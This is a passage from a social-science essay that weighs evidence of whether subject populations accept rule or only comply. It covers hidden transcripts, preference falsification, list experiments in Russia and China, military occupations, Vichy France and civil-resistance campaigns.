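In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the American political scientist James C. Scott describes Sedaka, his pseudonym for a rice-growing village of seventy households in Kedah, Malaysia, where he did fieldwork between 1978 and 1980. Combine harvesters had arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. The poor were careful to conform in public, but behind the backs of the rich they gossiped, used rude nicknames and complained of stinginess.

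Scott calls what people say in front of the powerful the public transcript, and what they say when the powerful can't hear them the hidden transcript. *Dans le dos du pouvoir* (Chantraine, 2008), a review of Scott's later book on the subject, summarizes his argument that dominated people have seldom accepted an ideology that justifies their position. More often, he argues, they have to keep quiet in public, and they resist when the powerful aren't looking.

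However, the gossip in Sedaka relied on standards that rich and poor shared, such as the duty of the well-off to be generous. The two sides disagreed about who had failed to meet those standards, but the gossip did not reject the whole social order. A villager who called a landlord a miser could still believe that a generous landlord deserved respect. Overhearing a hidden transcript reveals that people have grievances, but one must listen longer to learn whether they object to the rulers or only to how the rulers behave.

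The villagers also resisted in practice, in ways that left almost no trace. Scott's *Everyday Forms of Resistance* gives the example of the Islamic tithe, a tenth of the rice harvest. People gave it locally and voluntarily until 1960, when the provincial authorities took it over and made farmers register their land so that officials could enforce payment. Some farmers never registered. Others declared too little land or too small a crop, delivered less than they had declared, or handed over grain that was damp or mixed with straw and stones. There were no riots, demonstrations or petitions, but in the area Scott sampled, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required.

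People also cheat on taxes they think are fair, so evasion alone does not show that the farmers objected to the official tithe. Scott has better evidence that they did. Most villagers kept giving private tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers, so they were willing to part with the grain. They complained that the official tithe fell on rice farmers and spared landlords and businessmen, and that none of the grain came back to the village's poor.

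The authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of farmers. Scott thinks they held back because the ruling party needed rural Muslim votes. A harsher government might have collected the whole tithe from farmers who resented it just as much, so the amount of tax a government receives depends as much on how hard it tries to collect as on what taxpayers think.

Scott disagreed with the Subaltern Studies historians, who studied revolts to learn what peasants thought. Chatterjee recalls that Scott accused them of romanticising the rebel peasant. Open rebellion was extremely rare in farming societies, Scott argued, and its absence did not mean that peasants accepted their position. Deserters and squatters may want the same things as mutineers and people who invade estates, but they try not to be noticed. Scott was wary of romanticising these quieter methods too, and *Thought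 Provokers* quotes his warning that they are "unlikely to do more than marginally affect" the exploitation that peasants face. A government can therefore lose a good deal of grain to such methods and remain firmly in power.

### Just or merely inevitable

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguishes two theories of false consciousness. In the "thick" theory, subordinate people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the "thin" theory, they only come to believe that it is inevitable. A farmer may, for example, put up with his landlord as he puts up with drought, without approving of either. Scott finds little evidence for the thick theory and considers the thin one more plausible.

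The political theorist Timothy Mitchell objected in 1990 that this concedes too much. He argued that if the poor think their exploitation is inevitable, that belief is itself an effect of power and is exactly what "hegemony" should describe.

Mitchell is right that rulers can cultivate a sense of inevitability, and a newspaper that convinces its readers that every alternative would be worse is using persuasion. But if people believe this because they have seen what happened to the last village that rebelled, their belief is an effect of coercion, like the belief that the British were invincible. In either case, a completion test that requires consent should not count people as consenting if they merely think their rulers can't be removed.

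The two beliefs also lead to different behaviour. Scott expects squatters who think the land is rightfully theirs to occupy it openly once that becomes comparatively safe, while people who believed the owner was entitled to it would have less reason to do so. This is another reason to look for evidence in periods when the state is weak.

### Acting "as if" in Syria

Some rulers demand more than silence. Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000, and official statements credited him with expertise in almost everything. One example called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Lisa Wedeen, an American political scientist who did fieldwork there, asked in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) why a government would spend so much money and effort on claims that hardly anyone believed, including the officials who made them.

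She argues that the government only needed people to act as if they revered the leader, whether or not they did, and that the acting itself helped keep him in power. In one of her stories, an officer visits a regiment and orders the soldiers to recount their dreams. Several describe glorious visions of the president. One describes an obscene dream, and the army beats and discharges him. The officer had no reason to think the other dreams were real, but he had learned which soldiers would say what he wanted.

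According to Wedeen, these performances show everyone present that the government can make people say ridiculous things. They also make participants complicit, since each person's applause adds to the pressure on the next. And they set clear rules for how a loyal citizen speaks, so officials can easily spot anyone who breaks them. She found that Syrians often shared their disbelief through jokes, cartoons and television comedies, some of which the censors allowed.

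If she is right, a crowd chanting a leader's name is evidence only that he can assemble a crowd. However, her method cannot show how many Syrians were only pretending. Jokes and private conversations show that disbelief was common and that people recognised it in one another, but some of those who laughed at the pharmacist claim may still have preferred Assad to any likely successor.

*The Reverse Cargo Cult* (Sonin, 2025) explains obvious lies differently. The Soviet Union held regular elections with one candidate and reported turnout and support of 99.9 per cent each. In Sonin's model, a politician who tells a lie that citizens can check changes their opinion of politicians in general, which makes them less willing to replace the one they have. At a seminar described in Stanford CDDRL's *Why Authoritarian Governments Tell Obvious Lies* (2026), Sonin argued that such propaganda affects how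 people reason even when they recognise the statements as false.

The lie Sonin describes persuades people of something other than what it asserts. They come to believe that the present government is no worse than any they could easily get, which is something like Hume's opinion of interest. The Syrians Wedeen describes need not believe even that. An election result of 99.9 per cent fits both accounts, so an observer cannot tell from it whether people hold that belief or merely comply.

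### Kuran's thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. A slight surge in the opposition's apparent size can then bring down a government that had looked unshakeable. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to the fall of communism in eastern Europe in 1989, which surprised leaders, participants and observers. He argues that people had hidden their antipathy, which gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility".

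His model builds on earlier work that *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must already be protesting before they will join. Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, but that is only 10 per cent of the group. Everyone else needs at least 20 per cent, so nobody joins.

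If the second person becomes a little bolder and will join at 10 per cent, two people protest. That is 20 per cent, which is enough for the third to join. Three bring in the fourth, four bring in the fifth, and so on until nine are protesting. The tenth stays at home because he would join only at 100 per cent, and nine protesters are only 90 per cent of the group.

The result is just as sensitive to the third person's threshold. If it is 30 instead of 20, the second person still joins, but the protest stops at two people.

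| Group | Thresholds (per cent) | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Second person bolder | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Second person bolder, third more cautious | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 2 |

Before the second person changed, every version of this group had one protester and nine people at home, so an observer who judged by behaviour would have called all the versions equally settled.

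A person's threshold depends on his fear of punishment as well as his dislike of the government, so a timid person who hates the government may have a higher threshold than a brave one who is only mildly annoyed. We therefore can't infer from a failed protest that people consented, or from a successful one that all nine had long been unhappy. It is even harder to find out after a government has fallen because, as Kuran pointed out, its former supporters then have reason to claim they were always against it.

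The model explains why revolts are hard to predict, but observers can't use it to tell which of two quiet countries is close to revolt, because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand. After the event, one can find thresholds to fit almost any outcome.

The example assumes that each person's private opinion is fixed, which may also be wrong. In *Endogenous Popularity* (2022), Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues gave some Russians negative information about President Vladimir Putin's approval ratings, and those people then reported less support for him, apparently sincerely. If people like a leader partly because they think others do, a fall in his apparent popularity could reduce his real popularity as well as encourage his secret opponents to speak.

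### List experiments in Russia

Surveys could in principle measure how many people are only pretending to accept their government, and they are the obvious way to find out whether people would accept rule by AI. But people who fear the government may also fear the interviewer. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own opinion.

Researchers randomly divide the sample into two groups. They show one group a list of three politicians and the other the same list with a fourth name added. They ask everyone how many of the politicians they support, but not which. Suppose each group has ten people, and the answers add up to 11 in the group that saw three names and 19 in the group that saw four. Because the groups were chosen at random, both should like the first three politicians about equally. The extra eight must come from the fourth name, so about 80 per cent of people support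 him.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, tried this in Russia with the Levada Center, a respected polling organisation, using nationally representative samples of about 1,600 people. In January 2015, people shown the names of three contemporary politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people also shown Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when interviewers asked directly. They concluded that most of his support was genuine.

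The method has a flaw when people support none of the listed politicians. Answering "none" when Putin is on the list reveals that they do not support him, so a frightened person may answer "one". If everyone who answered "one" in January 2015 had really meant "none", support for Putin would have been only 44 to 47 per cent. Frye and colleagues thought this very unlikely, because it would mean that nobody supported only Putin.

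A second bias, called artificial deflation, works in the other direction. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, which makes the added name look less popular than it is. Researchers can check for this by adding a name that people have no reason to lie about. The team used Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba. His support was 60 per cent when they asked directly and 51 per cent by the list, a gap about as large as Putin's. They found no gap for "over 55" in a list of personal characteristics, so the problem may be specific to questions about politicians.

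The check became much more important when the team repeated the work. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that the lists now put Putin's support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers in 2020 and 2021. But Castro's gap had also grown, from 9 points in 2015 to 22, and the team found a 22-point gap for a newly added figure, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982. Without these comparisons, Putin's results would have suggested that many Russians had become afraid to admit their opposition. The table gives some of the results, with a range where the team used more than one list or survey.

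| Survey | Name added | Support when asked directly | Support by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| February–March 2021 | Alexei Navalny, opposition leader | 20–22% | 15–23% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23–40% |

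A rough correction adds Castro's gap to Putin's list figure. In March 2021 this gives Putin 62 to 66 per cent, against 63 per cent when respondents were asked directly. In June 2022 it gives 77 or 86 per cent, depending on the type of list, against 84. The correction assumes that deflation is the same for both men, but nobody knows whether it is, and each list estimate could be out by about nine or ten points either way. Frye and colleagues are more cautious but reach a similar conclusion, that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some concealment.

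Navalny is the exception, because his support hardly differed between the two methods, although he had just been arrested and people had good reason to hide their support. If the lists undercounted support for him as they did for Castro, his true support was well above what people told interviewers.

Even a perfect measure of Putin's popularity would not measure consent to his rule. The survey asked whether people supported his activities as president. Most voters in a democracy may disapprove of their prime minister without doubting his or her right to govern, and someone in Russia could approve of Putin's foreign policy and still want a free election.

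### List experiments in China

Chinese surveys that ask directly find almost unanimous support for the government. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters*, discusses a list experiment by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick that suggests many respondents are concealing their real views. They ran online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, using quotas to match the 2010 census. About 95 per cent of respondents said directly that they supported the leadership of Xi Jinping, but the list experiment put support at 65 to 70 per cent. More than 85 per cent said directly that China's system of government is the best, compared with an estimate of just over 50 per cent from the list experiment.

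When people who were unwilling to protest were asked directly for their reason, only 8 per cent said they feared the consequences. By the list method, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents would stay away from protests out of fear.

Carter, Carter and Schick regard their estimates of support as upper limits, since people who suspect online surveillance may not trust a list either. The Russian results are a reason to doubt this, because artificial deflation would make support look too low. The Chinese study did not include a harmless political figure, like Castro, to test for deflation.

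Deflation cannot explain the finding about fear, because deflation would lower that figure and the list raised it. Careless answers might explain it, since random errors tend to push an estimate towards 50 per cent. The researchers checked for carelessness by asking about harmless subjects such as hiking, both directly and in a list, and found that about half of respondents gave answers that did not match. Leaving these people out made little difference to the results, which is reassuring, but about half is still a very high rate of error.

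Other studies find less concealment. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China abolished the limit on presidential terms. When asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, compared with an estimated 76.7 per cent in the list experiment. For local government the gap was only about five points. An earlier face-to-face survey of a national sample had found a gap of four points for the central government, while two online studies had found gaps of 25 and 28 points.

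Support for abolishing the term limit was much weaker. When asked directly, about 60 per cent of those who took a side were in favour, but the list estimate was nearly 23 points lower. So people may trust a government in general but reject a decision that extends its leader's power, which a single question about trust would not have shown.

Truex thinks that expressed support for the Communist Party is almost certainly inflated but that real support is still broad. He also says that nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a valid way of asking sensitive questions. Online samples contain too many young, urban and educated people, and he has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. This is a serious gap for a test of conquest, because the poorly represented groups include those most likely to regard the government as foreign.

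*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020), by Shen and Truex, compares how often people say "don't know" or refuse to answer when asked about the government with how often they do so on other political questions. Truex reports that by this measure about 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes. But people can also say "don't know" because they don't know, and the method misses anyone who gives a false answer instead of declining to answer.

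Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, use a statistical method that groups people by their whole pattern of answers to look for true supporters, candid non-supporters and people who falsify their preferences. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which questions are sensitive, but the method can only suggest that a group is lying. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) notes recent evidence that preference falsification may be less common than researchers have assumed, and that direct questions may sometimes work better than list experiments. The dispute is still open, which is a reason to doubt any single figure for what people under an authoritarian government really think.

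### Talking to strangers and friends

Researchers can also ask people where they would be willing to speak. *Train, Inner Circle, Kremlin* (Zvonovsky, Khodykin and Rogov, 2025) describes a February 2025 survey in which Russians imagined meeting a stranger on a train who disagreed with them about the war in Ukraine. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent said they supported the war, 11 per cent opposed it and 37 per cent gave no clear answer. Among supporters, 43 per cent were willing to discuss the war with the stranger, compared with 25 per cent of opponents. Supporters therefore outnumbered opponents by nearly five to one in the whole survey, but by eight to one among people willing to discuss the war with the stranger.

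When people described their own friends, relatives and colleagues, about 27 per cent said their circle was evenly divided, and another 13 per cent said that most of it did not support the war. Rogov estimates from these answers that 30 to 40 per cent of Russians probably opposed the war, about three times as many as said so.

His estimate assumes that everyone's circle is the same size and that the circles do not overlap. People may also misjudge their friends, or describe their own opinion as a friend's. Still, asking about other people seems to make it easier to talk, since only 10 per cent had trouble answering the question about their circle, whereas 37 per cent gave no clear answer about themselves.

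### What each sign is worth

Any sign of acceptance is better evidence when people could have acted differently without suffering much for it. A vote in a contested secret ballot is better evidence than a vote for the only candidate, and a volunteer is better evidence than a recruit whose village had to fill a quota. An observer should also check whether several signs point to the same conclusion, choosing signs that would mislead in different ways. If people praise the government to interviewers, to their friends, and when policing has broken down, fear is a poor explanation for all three.

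| Sign | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No revolt | Too few people are willing to start or join one | People may hate the government but wait for others to move first, or resist in ways that officials don't notice |
| Taxes paid | The government can collect, and people find paying better than the alternatives | People may pay from fear. Low receipts can also mislead, since people evade taxes under governments they accept |
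| Enlistment | The government can obtain soldiers by pay, loyalty or force | Recruits may need the wages or have no real choice, and some may desert later |
| Votes | In a free contest, which candidate people prefer. In a one-candidate election, that the government can get people to the polls | Officials may invent the figures, and people may vote as a performance. Even a free vote for a party may not be a vote for the system |
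| Survey answers | What people are willing to tell an interviewer, or to reveal through a list | Fear can inflate direct answers, deflation can lower list estimates, and samples may leave out the groups that matter most |
| Private talk | What people say when they think the rulers can't hear | Friends put pressure on one another too, people grumble about governments they accept, and outsiders hear only a small and unrepresentative part |

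## How long rule without acceptance lasts

An observer who finds that most people do not accept their rulers might conclude that the takeover is incomplete, or that it is unstable, meaning that these rulers are more likely to lose power than rulers whom people accept. The two conclusions need different evidence, though it is easy to treat one as following from the other.

Whether a takeover is complete depends partly on what "complete" means. If a conquest is complete only when the conquered accept it, then no length of successful rule can disprove that definition. The 182 years of British rule in India show only how much a conqueror can have without being accepted. The claim that unaccepted rule tends to fall, however, is a prediction about stability, and events could prove it wrong.

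If Guha is right about the Raj, India refutes the strongest version of the prediction, that unaccepted rule soon collapses. But one case can't show whether a lack of acceptance makes rule more fragile. Suppose accepted rulers have a one in 200 chance of losing power in any given year, and unaccepted rulers one in 100. Accepted rulers then have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting 182 years, and unaccepted rulers about 16 per cent, so a run as long as the Raj's would not be very surprising in either group. Historians also pay more attention to the Raj because it lasted, so it is a poor sample of conquests in general.

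The end of British rule in India doesn't settle whether acceptance makes rule last either. Britain left after a world war that had drained its finances, with a new Labour government in London and a nationalist movement that had been organising for decades. Nobody can observe whether Britain would have stayed longer if Indians had consented to its rule, so answering the question requires comparing many cases.

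### Occupiers who planned to leave

In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), the political scientist David Edelstein compared 24 military occupations, beginning with the allied occupation of France after Napoleon's defeat. He counts foreign control as an occupation only if the occupier intended from the start to leave. This rules out colonies such as British India. It also rules out Nazi rule in France, because Germany meant to keep control there.

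Edelstein asked whether each occupation protected the occupier's interests long after the troops left, and whether the results justified the cost. "Security" occupations aimed only to stop the occupied country from becoming a threat or destabilising its region. "Comprehensive" occupations also tried to give the country a particular political system and a productive economy.

| Type of occupation | Success | Mixed | Failure |
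|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 13 |

An occupation can count as a failure in this table even if the occupier never lost control. American forces occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and left when the US government no longer saw a foreign threat that justified staying, but Edelstein counts the occupation as a failure. The 13 failures therefore don't show how often subjects throw out rulers they don't accept.

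He argues that an occupation needs years to achieve anything, but a long one tends to provoke nationalist resistance and exhaust the occupier's patience. An occupation can last long enough to succeed if the population needs help rebuilding after a war, if it fears the same enemy as the occupier, or if the occupier convinces it that the troops will leave. Eleven of the 13 occupations in which people did not need help failed, while five of the seven in which they wanted it succeeded. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany from 1949, recalled that the Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but were criticized more elsewhere.

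All three conditions give people a reason to put up with foreign rule, so the study is some evidence that acceptance helps. However, six of the seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Fear of the Soviet Union may explain most of them, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than six. Edelstein also acknowledges that the coding depends on his judgement, but he thinks changing a few marginal cases would not alter the pattern.

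A conqueror who plans to stay can't use the third condition, which depends on a promise to leave. Even so, nationalism may not make his position hopeless. The political scientist Adria Lawrence, who studied the French colonial empire, argues that nationalism is not an automatic response to subordination and depends on how rulers and subjects deal with each other.

### What conquerors took from industrial countries

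In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman concluded that a ruthless enough conqueror could profit from an industrial country whose people did not want him there. Many scholars thought otherwise, because they expected strikes, sabotage and guerrilla war to cost more than the conqueror could collect. Liberman studied five cases, including Japan's empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He also thought modern economies gave a conqueror more to take and more ways to force people to hand it over.

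Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review of the book, reports his estimate that a surly vassal is worth about half as much, in economic terms, as a committed ally. Suppose, for example, that an ally would contribute 40 of every 100 units it produces to a war, and that a conquered country contributes 20. If policing the country uses up 5, the conqueror keeps 15. Because his subjects are unwilling, he gets less than half of what an ally would contribute, but he is still better off staying.

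France is the best-documented example. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, the country paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and the 1943 payments equalled 55.5 per cent of French output. Germany's reparations after the First World War came to 83 per cent of one year's output, paid between 1923 and 1931. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) estimates that the French payments required cutting consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. The draft of French workers to Germany, along with wage and price controls, added to the burden.

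In *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, White attributes this steady flow of resources to the collaboration of the French elite and the passive acquiescence of most of the population. Neither required the French to think Germany was entitled to the money.

Liberman writes that West Europeans "appeared willing to collaborate indefinitely". He thinks they might still be working for the Nazis if the German army had remained loyal and brutal and the Allies had not come. He is guessing what would have happened after 1944 from only four years of occupation. He also assumes that the army would have stayed loyal, which Hume and Weber thought a ruler could not take for granted.

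In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) raises two objections. The first is that Liberman's cases are biased, because he studied only countries that a conqueror controlled well enough to attempt extraction. A population that fights hard against invasion may never appear in such a sample. France fell in six weeks, and some of the reasons may also have made it easy to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit if Germany had managed to invade it.

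Brooks's second objection is that the Soviet empire did not pay. He cites an estimate that by 1980 the empire cost the Soviet Union as much as 3 per cent of its national product, with 64 per cent of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report put the subsidy to the East European allies at 17 billion dollars a year, which shocked the Soviet premier. Brooks thinks this expense was a principal reason Moscow gave up the region.

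Rule without acceptance lasted more than forty years in Eastern Europe and, if he is right, ended largely because the rulers no longer thought it worth the expense. About 2 per cent of national product is a heavy but bearable burden, and a Soviet government with other priorities might have kept paying it. How long such rule lasts therefore depends partly on what the rulers want from it, and an occupier who wants a profit will leave sooner than one who wants a barrier against invasion.

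### The line across France

Conquerors often govern through local officials, whom people may resist less than they would foreigners. This is hard to test because an occupier is likely to hand power to local people where he already expects little trouble. Simply comparing places run by local officials with places run by foreigners would therefore make local rule look more effective than it is.

Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to avoid this problem by studying wartime France. Under the armistice of 1940, Germany directly occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, while the French government at Vichy, which collaborated with Germany, governed the rest. Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact route of the demarcation line between the two zones was locally arbitrary, so a village just north of it would have been much like a village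 just south of it. Any sharp difference in resistance at the line would then be an effect of who governed.

They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side. They attributed this to co-optation, the practice of giving potential opponents a share in power. Groups that gained authority under Vichy were less likely to resist, and violent resistance was greater in areas dominated by groups Vichy had shut out.

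Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the demarcation line was far from arbitrary. Three days before armistice talks began, Hitler gave his generals seven guidelines. The only one about the shape of the occupied zone required routes across central France and down the Atlantic coast to stay in German hands. The towns named along these routes were all on double-track main railway lines, and the Germans drew the line to keep those railways on their side. Railways were also the Resistance's preferred target for sabotage. In the four departments that Ferwerda and Miller studied, only 17 per cent of communes, the smallest units of French local government, had a double-track railway, but 78 per cent of the sabotage took place in those communes.

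Kocher and Monteiro then used Ferwerda and Miller's sabotage figures to compare similar communes. The table gives the average number of attacks per commune, leaving out communes that the line crossed.

| Communes compared | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 km of the line, with double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Within 10 km of the line, without | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| All four departments, with double-track railway | 1.81 | 2.07 |
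| All four departments, without | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The railway makes a very large difference and the zone hardly any. The dates are also a problem for the original study, because only 32 of the 686 attacks with complete dates happened before the Germans abolished the line in early 1943. After that, Resistance fighters from the Vichy side could cross a few kilometres into the former German zone to reach a better target.

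Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015 that railway sabotage was still higher on the German side after they adjusted for total track length. But they counted a kilometre of double track as two kilometres of single track. Kocher and Monteiro object that this greatly understates the importance of main lines, since a branch line between two small towns was hardly worth attacking. Ferwerda and Miller found no significant difference between the zones when they measured attacks per kilometre of multiple-track railway alone.

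Kocher and Monteiro's criticism is convincing, but local rule may still have had an effect. Within five kilometres of the line, communes with a main railway averaged 3.4 attacks on the German side and 2.3 on the Vichy side. There were only 31 such communes, so chance could easily produce a gap this large or hide a real one.

A similar comparison is possible in Italy, where Germany took direct control of parts of the north-east in 1943 and left the rest of the north under Fascist rule. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) finds harsher persecution in the areas under direct German control, and more support there for radical opposition parties after the war. Because the same areas had both foreign control and harsher repression, it is difficult to tell which produced the later radicalism.

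### Campaigns to remove a government

If rulers depend on obedience, as Sharp argued, organised refusal ought to bring many of them down. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested this in a 2008 article and a 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. In their data, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. They thought nonviolent campaigns did better mainly because more people could join, which gave the campaigns more ways to pressure the government and win over its soldiers and police.

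Nonviolent campaigns had their largest advantage over violent ones against domestic governments, and only a slight advantage against foreign occupiers. No nonviolent campaign for secession succeeded, while four of the 41 violent ones did. Foreign rulers may be harder to pressure because they depend less on the people protesting.

The 53 per cent figure covers only campaigns that attracted at least 1,000 people. It leaves out places where fear or surveillance kept people from organising, however much they hated their ruler. It therefore doesn't measure the chance that an unaccepted ruler will fall.

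Resistance campaigns have also become much less likely to succeed. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the data to 2019. About 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent did from 2010 onwards. The success rate of violent campaigns fell even further, to 8 per cent. Max Fisher reported in *The New York Times* in September 2022 that early figures for the 2020s suggested about one in six protest movements seeking systemic change succeeded. That figure covers only a few years and predates the mass protests that brought down the governments of Bangladesh in 2024 and Nepal in 2025.

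Chenoweth proposes several causes. Governments have learned from one another how to divide movements and provoke them into violence. Campaigns have become smaller, with peak participation averaging 1.3 per cent of the population since 2010, compared with 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. They also rely more on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than strikes do. People can use social media to gather a crowd before anyone has built an organisation that can negotiate or keep discipline, and the police can use it to identify who was there.

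The success rate may also have fallen because more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, and many of them may have had prospects too poor for people to have started them in the past. The data can't easily separate these causes. But it is hard to believe that the success rate halved because people became twice as willing to accept their governments, so much of the change must come from what rulers and organisers do.

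Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders. In Bangladesh in August 2024, Reuters reported, the army chief and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country the next day. In Bahrain, a campaign that began in 2011 failed even though an unusually large share of the population protested. Many of Bahrain's police came from abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help the government.

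### Fair rule and missing alternatives

The American sociologist Michael Hechter argues in *Alien Rule* (2013) that people can come to regard foreign rulers as legitimate if they govern fairly and effectively. Effective rulers provide what people want, such as order, roads and honest courts. Fair rulers share out benefits and burdens without favouring their own group. One of his examples is medieval Genoa, where feuding clans agreed to bring in an outsider, called a podestà, to govern the city for a fixed term. They trusted him partly because he belonged to none of the clans.

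Genoa chose its podestà, so its case is not much like conquest. Japanese colonial rule is a closer case. In 2009, Hechter, Matesan and Hale compared Taiwan, which Japan ruled from 1895 to 1945, with Korea, which it annexed in 1910. Koreans resisted more, which the three attribute to less fair government and to Japan's treatment of the Korean elite, which lost more of its authority and had fewer reasons to collaborate. However, Korea had been a kingdom for centuries, while Taiwan had been part of the Chinese empire, so Koreans might have resisted more even if Japan had governed both in the same way. Less resistance in Taiwan also doesn't prove that the Taiwanese accepted Japanese rule, since they may have hidden their dissent better or expected to lose.

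If Hechter is right, a conquest can become complete, to the point where the conquered consent to it. His theory would also explain why the British could keep some Indians' support only on certain conditions, because a foreign government that taxes its subjects to serve its own country will find it hard to look fair for long.

The Polish-American political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in a 1986 essay that a regime's stability depends on whether people have an alternative they prefer, not on whether the regime is legitimate. He developed the idea in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). In his view, someone who hates the government has no real choice until a party, union or movement offers a different future that others might also support. He pointed out that some authoritarian governments had lasted forty years despite lacking legitimacy from the beginning.

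Poland, where he grew up, illustrates the argument and its limits. The Solidarity trade union, founded in 1980, gave Poles an organised alternative and had around ten million members at its height. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, banned the union and stayed in power until 1989. An alternative may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to bring down a regime. In 1989 the Soviet Union was no longer prepared to send troops, which gave Solidarity a much better chance of success.

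Przeworski complained that theories of legitimacy are often circular, because writers take a regime's collapse as proof that it had lost legitimacy. His own theory becomes circular too if someone decides only after a regime has fallen that an alternative was available. To test it, an observer has to record, while the regime is still in power, which opposition groups exist and what they can do. Belief also still matters indirectly, since people who are content with their rulers have little reason to build an alternative.

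Johannes Gerschewski, a German political scientist, combines several of these explanations in *The Three Pillars of Stability* (2013), which argues that autocracies rest on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation means trying to convince people that the regime deserves support. Repression ranges from shooting protesters to denying a critic a job. Co-optation ties useful people to the regime with offices, contracts or seats in a parliament. The pillars can strengthen one another, as when a government cites a co-opted religious leader's support to justify its rule. One pillar can also sometimes make up for weakness in another.

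The Raj fits this scheme well. It sought legitimacy through improvement and the Queen's promises, repressed opposition with the police and the army, and co-opted Indians through the princes and legislative councils. Even if its claims to legitimacy convinced few people, repression and co-optation could still support British rule. Gerschewski's scheme therefore explains how a regime can be stable without much acceptance. But if each pillar can replace another, almost any result can look consistent with the theory unless it rules out some combinations. His later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* (2023), does this to some extent. Using 45 regimes in East Asia, he argues that durable autocracies tend either to mobilise people behind an ideology and repress enemies harshly, or to keep people out of politics with economic growth and milder repression.

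Hechter's theory bears on both completeness and stability, because consent won by good government would make rule more secure. Przeworski's concerns stability alone.

### What repression costs

Rulers who lack consent have to spend more to get the same obedience, most obviously on manpower. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and well over 150,000 informers. Yet the government could not rely on its security forces to stop protests. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers waiting for them did not open fire.

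A ruler must keep such people loyal as well as pay them to turn up. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that a dictator who depends on soldiers to suppress his subjects must give the soldiers the resources to do it, which they can also use to make demands of him or remove him. Hiring foreigners, as Bahrain did, makes the police less likely to sympathise with protesters, but foreigners also expect pay and may leave if the regime seems to be losing.

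Subjects also make rule without acceptance more expensive and less profitable. People who fear the government hide what they think, so it doesn't know whom to worry about and has to watch everyone. Unwilling workers produce less and hand over less, as in Liberman's comparison of vassals and allies. A government that can't afford to hold a district may give it up. Ricart-Huguet and McAlexander argue in *State disengagement as a response to low-level conflict* that weak colonial states sometimes responded to resistance by pulling back, when they could neither repress it nor accept its demands. A state that pulls back saves the cost of policing but loses the revenue.

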